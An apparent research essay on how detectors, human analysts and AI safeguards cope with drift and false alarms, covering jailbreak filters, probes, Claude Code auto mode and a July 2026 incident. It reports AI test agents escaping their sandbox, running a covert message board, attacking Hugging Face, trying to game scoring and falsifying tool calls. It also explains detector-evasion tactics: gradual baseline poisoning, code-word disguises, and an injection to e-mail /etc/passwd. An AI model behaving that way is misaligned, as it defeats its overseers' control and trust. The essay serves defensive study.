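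3. Put ten other harmful requests, each concerning a different kind of harm, into the same surrounding text, and send the results to a small test model.
4. Raise an alarm if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

Suppose a prompt tells the chatbot to play a robot without rules and then asks how to steal a car. If the robot story also gets answers to requests about fraud and weapons, it is a reusable jailbreak. If the test model refuses the new requests, the story probably didn't cause the original answer. A long story written for one purpose may get ten harmful answers of the same kind, which count as only one kind of harm.

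At a false positive rate of 1 percent, active monitoring caught 96 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 82 percent of all jailbreaks. It did worse than the self-trained detector on these prompts, but its performance stayed constant over the ten months. It did better than the self-trained detector on two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. It caught 79 percent of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers, while the self-trained detector caught 14 percent. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51 and 10 percent.

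An attacker can rewrite a jailbreak in many ways, but the new version must still be able to get harmful answers. A test of that ability should therefore stay accurate for longer than a test of wording. However, active monitoring raises an alarm only after the chatbot has answered, and each suspected jailbreak requires ten more answers from the test model. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to show new attacks to analysts, who could then add them to the first detector's training data.

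### Old templates and newer attacks

The study covers only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that work with many different requests. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. They also kept the protected model fixed, which rules out one of the three kinds of change. Most of the dates come from their model of how users choose jailbreaks, so the slow drift that makes self-training work may partly depend on that model. The prompts are from 2023, when many people copied jailbreaks from public lists.

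Newer evidence also suggests that attacks outpace fixed filters, though it is less informative about how quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which deployed filters missed a growing share of attacks over several months. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor deployed on March 30, 2026, after training it on about 200,000 records. From April to June, a monitoring system found threats that got past the filter, and the developers chose six to study. Three used new disguises (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols), and three involved harmful subjects that the filter didn't yet cover, including help with gambling. The six cases led to six new versions of the filter. Because the developers selected these cases, they don't show what share of attacks the filter missed.

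For agents, researchers have changed the system deliberately instead of following it over time. King and colleagues switched to a different agent program, and Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names. Each change made a detector much less accurate. An ordinary software update could have similar effects. Maggi and colleagues' approach might help, since an agent's list of available tools shows a new tool much as a web page shows a new field.

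### Shifting the model of normal behaviour

Regular retraining gives attackers another way in. Instead of disguising an attack, they can gradually teach the detector that it is normal.

Suppose a detector watches the accountant whose account averages 40 requests an hour. It raises an alarm at 30 requests above the average for the previous week, so the limit is 70. An intruder who needs to send 95 requests an hour takes over the account for half of its active hours:

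| Week | Limit | Intruder's requests per hour | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 69 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 84.5 | 84 | 62 |
| 3 | 92 | 91 | 65.5 |
| 4 | 95.5 | 95 | |

The intruder reaches 95 in the fourth week without setting off an alarm. If the intruder had only a fifth of the active hours, the limit could never rise above 77.5, because the accountant's own requests would keep lowering the average.

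Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied an anomaly detector that looked for unusual traffic volumes in a large network. They showed that an attacker could add extra traffic in small steps over several retraining periods until the detector missed a later attack. Kloft and Laskov analysed detectors that measure how far new data is from an average of past data. How far an attacker could move that average depended on how the detector replaced old data and on what share of the new data the attacker controlled. If that share was small enough, the attack failed.

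Self-training has the same weakness. When the detector misses a jailbreak, the jailbreak enters the next training set labeled "harmless", and the detector may learn to accept others like it. Piet and colleagues found no such corruption and attributed this to the slow drift, but nobody in their data was trying to corrupt the detector. On a public chatbot, an attacker could try to do so by opening many accounts and sending thousands of prompts.

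Updates to a detector are safer if they rely on information that attackers can't write. Maggi and colleagues used the application's pages, which an outsider can't change without breaking into the server. They acknowledged that an intruder who did break in could make the detector learn malicious changes as normal. For a chatbot, people could label a random sample of prompts every week, and the operator could test each new version of the detector on a fixed set of old attacks before releasing it.

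### Fast updates

Another response to drift is to accept that new attacks will get through and shorten the time they work for. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this with jailbreaks. After seeing a few examples of a new attack, a developer generates many variants and retrains a filter on them. This substantially reduced the success of both those attacks and related ones, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates the search for new attacks and simulates a defence that updates itself by reading research papers on jailbreaks in order of publication.

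*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this commercially. Every night, a program collects new research papers and security reports. It ranks each threat, giving most weight to the technique and the credibility of the source, and less to which models are vulnerable and how easy the attack is to carry out. Analysts review the highest-ranked threats and write signatures for those with a recognizable pattern, using YARA, a tool for describing malware by strings and patterns.

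Cisco tests each signature on its whole collection of prompts before releasing it gradually to customers. Retraining the machine-learning models takes longer, and releasing a new version takes days to weeks. The new version first runs in "shadow mode", where it classifies prompts but doesn't block any, so staff can compare its results with those of the old version. Customers can switch back to the old version if something goes wrong.

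Cisco's use of signatures for urgent updates closely resembles the way Snort's users shared rules within hours of a new attack. Swanda and colleagues prefer signatures for these updates because it is easier to predict how they will affect other inputs. A retrained model may block prompts that it used to accept, much as adding reference prompts for one family of jailbreaks made MTK miss others. Swanda and colleagues don't report how quickly Cisco's signatures reach customers or how many attacks the signatures stop, so their account describes one company's practice without showing how effective it is.

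Fast updates are most useful against attacks that many people copy, because an update made after the first attacks can protect later targets. They do less against an attacker who writes a new injection for a single target. An attacker with an automated search like Nasr and colleagues' could probably find a new way past the filter long before a retrained model finished its weeks of testing.

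## Studies of the people who handle alarms

Most remedies for drift rely on people to label new prompts, review threats or check what a filter has set aside. In network security, people also decide what to do about most alarms. The fourth prediction is that people will stop paying attention to alarms if too many are false. Interviews and fieldwork suggest that this happens, but the clearest measurement comes from an experiment with an AI coding agent.

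### From alarm to investigation

Large organizations usually send their alarms to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for intrusions and responds to them. Some run their own SOC, and others hire a company that monitors many customers. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe the usual steps:

1. Firewalls, intrusion detectors and servers send their records and warnings to a central program called a SIEM (security information and event management system).
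2. The SIEM converts the records to one format and raises an alarm when they match a rule, such as two tools reporting the same machine.
3. An analyst decides whether the alarm is real, often with the help of a playbook, which lists the checks to make. This step is called triage.
4. If the alarm seems serious, the analyst passes it to more experienced staff, who investigate and try to contain the attack.

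Analysts need local knowledge to triage alarms. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Another analyst had learned to look up customers' working hours, because some networks are silent on Fridays.

### Ten minutes per alarm

The time a security operations center (SOC) needs each day to handle alarms is the number of alarms times the minutes each one takes. *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who worked as an analyst for the study and took about ten minutes to trace each malware alarm through several sets of records. With at least 15 alarms a day, this took two and a half hours.

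Mulligan (2014) told the Senate in *Written Testimony* that systems at Target, a large US retailer, logged more than a billion activities a day. Software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the security operations center, which opened dozens of cases. If 300 events reached the center, the software had set aside all but about three activities in ten million. At ten minutes each, those events would still take 50 hours to review, or the full shifts of about six analysts.

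Some SOCs have much less time per alarm. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, the participants who received over 100,000 alerts a day worked in SOCs with fewer than 20 analysts. If 19 analysts did nothing else for eight hours, they would have 5.5 seconds per alert. Kruegel and Vigna thought one or two employees could look through their detector's 4,944 daily alarms at Google, but two people working eight hours would have less than 12 seconds per alarm.

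The same calculation gives the highest false positive rate that a security operations center can handle. Three analysts working eight-hour shifts can check 144 alarms a day at ten minutes each. If the detector classifies a million events a day, its false positive rate can be at most about 0.014 percent.

### What analysts call a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. They recruited through professional contacts, so the sample isn't representative. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. Yet only six thought intrusion detectors were inadequate, while seven thought they weren't.

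The 99 percent in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate. Other participants gave different figures, including one who found 50 real threats in every 200 alerts. The interviews also showed that many of these "false positives" were what one participant called benign triggers, in which the detector correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but there is a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will repeatedly raise alarms at a company that knowingly uses old software. One customer apparently sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

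Earlier interviews by Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, seemed to contradict the survey. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the analysts in that study didn't consider false positives a major problem. One reason may be that analysts who blame the company's old software for an alarm don't count it against the detector.

A benign trigger still takes up an analyst's time and counts towards the FPR, but it needs a different remedy. A better detector of old Java versions would raise just as many alarms, while an exception for the company's known machines would remove most of them. Prompt filters also have benign triggers, such as tutorials that quote a prompt injection.

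The analysts valued alarms that combined evidence from several sources, especially when they had written the rules themselves for the network they were watching. At companies that monitor other organizations, some analysts also felt pressure to report anything suspicious because missing an attack could make them look incompetent, which leaves the customer with part of the work of checking alarms.

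### Alarms without a stated cause

Several interviewees complained about commercial tools that don't show why they raised an alarm. The analyst may get only a one-sentence description and then have to inspect the raw network packets, which doesn't help if the traffic is encrypted. One interviewee said it was hard to respect a detector that didn't show the basis for its alarms, and another said that vague alarms could lead to no action.

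Many of these tools use signatures, so a reason for the alarm exists, but the vendor keeps it secret. With an anomaly detector, there is often no reason beyond a score. The analyst knows where to start after the etc/passwd alarm, but after the alarm about the accountant's 95 requests, the analyst must find out which files the account requested, whether the accountant was working that night, and whether the company was closing its books.

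Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to judge a signature alarm and 20 to judge an anomaly alarm. In an eight-hour day, the analyst can handle 96 signature alarms but only 24 anomaly alarms. The anomaly detector would need a quarter of the signature detector's FPR to create the same amount of work. These times are invented because neither the interviews nor the fieldwork timed the two kinds of alarm separately.

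Only two of the 20 people surveyed used tools based on machine learning. One interviewee expected tools that learn normal behaviour to raise many false alarms, because people don't do the same things every day. Another participant said that no official body could approve such tools for government networks, and a third lacked the historical data to train them.

Analysts can find it hard to explain their own decisions too. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees real alarms from their own SOC. The employees judged 83 percent of cases correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. If this is typical, much of what analysts know about their networks would be hard to write into a playbook or teach to a program.

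### Boredom and burnout

For the 2017 study, an anthropologist trained computer science students in fieldwork. Over four years, the students worked as analysts in two university SOCs and three corporate ones. They had expected urgent investigations and teamwork, but within weeks they found the work mostly boring. Managers counted how many cases each analyst closed because they had to show their superiors that the SOC was worth its cost. This encouraged analysts to close easy alarms quickly and pass on anything difficult.

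*A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, 2015) describes how security analysts can burn out. The researchers based their account on six months in one corporate security operations centre and checked it against notes from a university centre. Managers give inexperienced analysts little access to systems and little freedom to depart from procedure. The analysts therefore can't investigate anything unusual, so they don't learn, and their managers continue to distrust them. The resulting burnout leads to poor judgements and frequent resignations.

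By this account, cutting false alarms wouldn't be enough to keep analysts attentive, because dull work and a lack of trust also make them less attentive. The fieldwork also didn't measure how often tired analysts missed real attacks, or whether they missed more as false alarms increased, so it supports the fourth prediction only indirectly.

The students also built a tool that gathered the relevant records and filled in most of the report automatically, which cut the ten-minute job to ten seconds. At that speed, 300 alarms would take 50 minutes. The tool did not reduce the number of false alarms, only the time spent on each. The manager then gave some of the work to an employee who normally handled legal compliance. That employee found the tool too technical, so the researchers redesigned it so that everyone in the SOC could use it.

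### The Target breach

In November 2013, thieves entered Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the tills to copy customers' card details, then installed another program on a server to send the data out. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reports that a detector from the security company FireEye raised an urgent alarm each time the thieves installed a version of the second program. Antivirus software had flagged the same server around the same time.

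Target's security team in Bangalore received the first alarms on November 30 and notified the head office in Minneapolis. The team there decided the activity "did not warrant immediate follow-up", according to the Associated Press' *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014). The thieves began removing data on December 2, and Target learned of the theft ten days later from the Justice Department. The thieves had taken the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

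The alarm had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave the staff very little information. FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this a common choice, because SOCs worry that an automatic response to a false alarm will disrupt the business.

The Target breach shows that a detector can work and still fail to prevent a theft. It is weaker evidence of alert fatigue. Mulligan testified that staff had evaluated the activity, so they don't seem to have overlooked it. The committee's report, which relied on press accounts, says only that staff might have taken the alarm for a false positive if the system raised alarms often, and doesn't say how often it did. The report also cites the contractor's poor security and the weak barriers between parts of Target's network as causes.

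The decision also looks worse in hindsight. Target's SOC received a few hundred events a day, and nobody has published how many similar alarms its staff had correctly dismissed. The thieves also made detection harder by sending the data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in normal daytime traffic.

### Permission prompts for a coding agent

The user of an AI agent often has a task like a SOC analyst's. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

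A permission prompt is similar to an alarm in that the user has to spot a rare dangerous case among many harmless ones, although a prompt can appear for a whole type of action whether or not the particular action looks suspicious. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

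Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. A classifier Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the fourth prediction. However, they missed more than four in five even at the start, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. Most testers may never have read the prompts closely. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

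The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. A professional SOC analyst, or a programmer whose own files were at risk, would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. A language model checks the rest in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and tends to block too much. The second reasons at length about whatever the first blocked and makes the final decision.

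Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A block by both stages multiplies the odds that an action is overeager by about 200, compared with 11 for the first stage alone. A TPR of 83 percent at an FPR of 0.4 percent on real traffic would count against the first prediction if the classifier were an anomaly detector, but it reads the commands and compares them with the user's instructions. The test also included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent.

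In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Analysts have a similar problem with benign triggers, where they can see what happened but not whether someone authorized it.

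Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier using some of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

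Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

### Automated triage and the base rate

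If software can sort real alarms from false ones faster and more consistently than people, limited human attention may no longer matter much. The counterargument is that such software is another detector, with its own false alarms and misses.

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alarms a day, of which five are real, and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take 167 hours. Three analysts could check 144 a day. If they picked alarms at random, on most days they would find a real one but miss the other four. Now suppose a language model first reviews every alarm and passes on 95 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the false ones. The analysts then receive about 55 alarms, which take nine hours to check, and on most days these include all five real ones.

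Automated triage is clearly worthwhile in this example, but it only reduces the base-rate problem. More than 90 percent of the alarms that reach the analysts are still false, so the analysts may still lose interest. The model also dismisses a real attack about once every four days, and no person will ever see those attacks.

Auto mode reduces the burden further by having the agent, rather than the user, respond to most false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17 percent of the early version's blocks would be correct, but after a wrong block the agent usually needs only one more attempt. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A SOC can't copy this so easily, because cutting off an employee or a server by mistake may be expensive.

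The number of blocks is a poor measure of how well such a system works. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10 percent of its sessions included a block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one false block, so false alarms alone could account for Gusto's figure.

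People may not be a good backup for the classifier either. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous commands that the classifier missed were apparently hard for people too. The testers refused only 5 percent of them (6 of 116), compared with 15 percent of those it caught. Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve every command would have raised the number of blocks from 937 to 943.

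There is less public evidence on language models that triage alarms in SOCs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks, links or explains alarms, and finds persistent gaps in the research. In *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (2025), Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues criticize the field's heavy reliance on proprietary datasets, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

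An intruder may also be able to influence an automated triager. Anthropic hides tool outputs and the agent's explanations from its classifier so that neither an injection nor the agent can cause it to allow an action. But a triager in a SOC usually has to read the records behind an alarm, and the intruder may have written some of them.

A SOC would also have trouble finding out what its triager misses. In the example, the model dismisses about 945 alarms a day, including one real attack every four days. An analyst who rechecked a random 20 of the dismissed alarms each day would find a missed attack about once every six months. The SOC could get an answer sooner by planting artificial attacks among the alarms, as Anthropic did with its prompts, but this would test only the kinds of attack the SOC's staff had thought of.

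## What deployed systems use

Detectors tend to stay in use when people or programs have time to respond to their alarms. In network security, these detectors mostly rely on signatures and hand-written rules, while anomaly detection is used for narrower tasks. Anthropic and Google mostly use classifiers trained on examples of attacks, and they send doubtful cases to a larger model instead of a person.

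### Rules for most attacks, anomaly detection for a few

Network operators relied almost entirely on signatures in 2010, and few of the practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' 2022 survey used tools based on machine learning. But signatures have become more general since Snort. They can describe behaviour, such as a program collecting passwords, instead of a string of bytes. These rules are still signatures, because somebody has to describe the hostile behaviour in advance. The security company Elastic matched the stages of a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to rules it already supplied. It did this after the break-in and has products to sell, so its post is better evidence of what current rules cover than of how well they work.

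Anomaly detection suits jobs where normal activity is steady, mistakes do little harm, or the right answer soon becomes known. One such job is defending against floods of traffic. Suppose the library's website gets about 200 requests a minute and rarely more than 1,000, and an attacker sends 50,000 to make it unusable. A threshold of 5,000 would catch the flood and almost never trigger otherwise. Mimicry doesn't help the attacker, because the damage comes from the volume. If a famous author's visit brings a real crowd to the site, it may slow everyone down by mistake for a few minutes, which is a minor inconvenience.

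Banks look for payments that are unusual for a customer, and they usually also look for patterns learned from past fraud. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 70 percent of the fraud at a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. The detector raises about 5,700 alarms a day, and only 12 percent are real. A security team that spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 950 hours a day to check them. But the bank can text each customer to ask about the payment. Most customers know the answer at once, and their replies give the bank correct labels for retraining.

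Unusual behaviour by an account can also trigger a quick check. A log-in from a new country may come from a masquerader or from an accountant on holiday. Asking for a one-time code takes the accountant a few seconds and stops most intruders who have only the password. Programs on laptops and servers, like sendmail before them, are easier to model than people. For example, a word processor that starts a command shell is unusual on almost any machine.

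Two companies that use detectors rather than sell them described their alarms after AI agents from an OpenAI test carried out the July break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an anomaly-detection pipeline in which a language model separates real signals from daily noise. Hugging Face discovered the break-in by correlating those signals. OpenAI's technical report on the incident mentions an alert for a port sweep, in which a program tries connections across a network to see what responds, and another for unusual calls to the system that manages identities. A rule can describe a port sweep, while the identity alert sounds more like anomaly detection. Both methods are therefore in use, though two companies are too few to show how common either is.

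### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first large jailbreak filter. The developers designed it to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical or biological weapons. They wrote a "constitution" that defines harmful and permitted content, and used it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One classifier checked each prompt, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it.

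*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first system added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. Attackers could also get past it by scattering the pieces of a request through harmless text or by having the model answer in code words. In the library's case, a reader might tell the chatbot to call the butler "the leek" and then ask how the novel ends. A classifier that sees only the answer, "the leek did it", would not flag it. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the prompt.

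Such disguises can make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74 percent correctly. When they wrapped the questions in two of the jailbreaks, its score fell to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. This is some evidence against the prediction that attackers can imitate normal inputs without losing much accuracy. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

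The table compares four systems and gives their computing costs relative to the older pair of classifiers. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
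| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system is the one Anthropic designed for production. A linear probe computes a score from the protected model's activations while the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent.

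The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already produced. For an open model of moderate size, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is difficult, because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag those. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

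1. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −1, the average is −0.44, so a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.
2. They gave most weight in training to the places where the score was highest. If two places score −2 and 3, the weights are proportional to e⁻² and e³, so the second gets 99.3 percent of the weight. The probe then pays almost no penalty for treating a harmless beginning as harmless.

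Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to get information about weapons. When the threshold was set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations, about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. The linear probes that Tehabsim and colleagues tested did much worse. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but several of Anthropic's choices probably helped. Its probe covers one narrow field, uses every layer of the model and checks the answer as well as the prompt. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists may notice its mistakes more than most users do.

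The probe's errors on jailbreak attempts were also more independent of the separate classifier's errors than two separate classifiers' errors were of each other. Combining the probe and the classifier therefore caught more attacks, though this measurement doesn't show whether their false alarms are independent.

The refusal rate fell from the 0.38 percent reported in 2025 to 0.05 percent, but some of that drop predates the new design, since the old type of system had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent in the newer comparison. The reduction in computation is much clearer.

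The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. They found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, but the difference could be due to chance. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, using considerable effort and automated tools. Their success fits the results of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests.

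A refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic, together with strong results in testing, counts against the prediction that false alarms will be the limiting factor. The false positive rate can't be much above 0.05 percent, because every false positive is counted as a refusal. Precision may still be very low. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with weapons, at least 98 percent of the refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic can tolerate this because a mistaken refusal denies one user one answer, whereas a missed attack could contribute to a catastrophe.

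### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. Harmful requests are particularly hard to identify in this area because they can look much like requests from people defending a network.

Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A common design averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless ones score −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is above zero. A prompt with 50 tokens of each kind averages 1.5 and triggers an alarm. If the same 50 harmful tokens are in a document of 10,000 tokens, the average is about −0.98 and the probe misses them. Another design, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

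Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest average over any ten tokens in a row. In the example, ten harmful tokens in a row would average 4 however long the document was. Training on long prompts gave similar results but raised training costs more than tenfold.

This failure is a kind of drift that can occur without a new attack, simply because users start pasting in whole reports or code libraries. The new designs handled long inputs, but Kramár and colleagues found that probes also needed varied training data, and that multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remained a problem. Their methods didn't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

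In Google's two-stage design, the probe classifies a prompt by itself when its score is very high or very low, and passes only the cases in between to a language model. When it passed about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. Google's design has no second check for a harmless prompt that gets a very high score, whereas Anthropic's larger classifier examines every exchange before the system refuses it. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes now in use in Gemini.

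### Google's scan of the web

Google has also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, to learn how common they are rather than to block them. Google's post on the scan describes an overwhelming number of false positives. Many of the matches were in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, the same kinds of page that Khodayari and colleagues had to exclude.

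For the scan, Google first looked for known injection patterns, then used Gemini to remove false matches, and finally had people review the results, according to SecurityWeek. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine tricks, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. One injection told the AI to e-mail the contents of `/etc/passwd`, according to the post as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The invented rule for the company's web server looks for the same string.

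Google found few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used recent research on a large scale. The rise in malicious injections that Khodayari and colleagues cite comes from repeated scans of different versions of the archive. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites.

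Google doesn't expect a lasting solution to indirect prompt injection, because both the models and the content they read keep changing (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

Anthropic's classifiers and Google's probes were trained on both labelled attacks and harmless text, and the web scan began with known injections. Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to judge whether an action fits the user's instructions. None of these systems learns only from normal use, so none is strictly an anomaly detector. Hugging Face's pipeline did look for departures from normal behaviour, and OpenAI's identity alert may have too, but they monitored servers and accounts rather than prompts.

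### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

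METR confirms that an outage on July 4 led to a security investigation the next day. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its remit, so most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own report:

| Date | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using a message board a month later |
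| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alarm after agents had overloaded a software service | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and fixed the flaw; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | Staff stopped the tests and, on July 20, linked them to the attack on Hugging Face |

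The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, after the first three signals and before the fourth. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

These failures are more like Target's than like a detector's failure to raise an alarm. In June the staff correctly traced the port sweep to its source, but the sweep may have looked like a benign trigger because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe for weaknesses. The responders also knew about the message board on June 27, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know that it existed or why it mattered.

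In the records METR investigated, the agents stated their aims openly in their reasoning, and one described the board as "a covert mailbox among agents". Once investigators knew where the messages were, a simple text search found 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board. That search was a signature, which nobody could have written before learning about the board.

A count of messages might have revealed the board sooner. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in a service meant for fetching software. METR estimated that, excluding the messages, less than 5 percent of the remaining entries looked like ordinary use. The service's narrow purpose made it a promising place for anomaly detection, but agents had been misusing it since May. A detector trained on its traffic in June might have treated message boards as normal.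 Gates and Taylor described this problem with training data that contains attacks.

The records were also not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined. All the cases it found were small tests, but larger falsifications could have misled a monitor that relied on those records. The agents showed no similar tendency to falsify their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed that nobody would score it.

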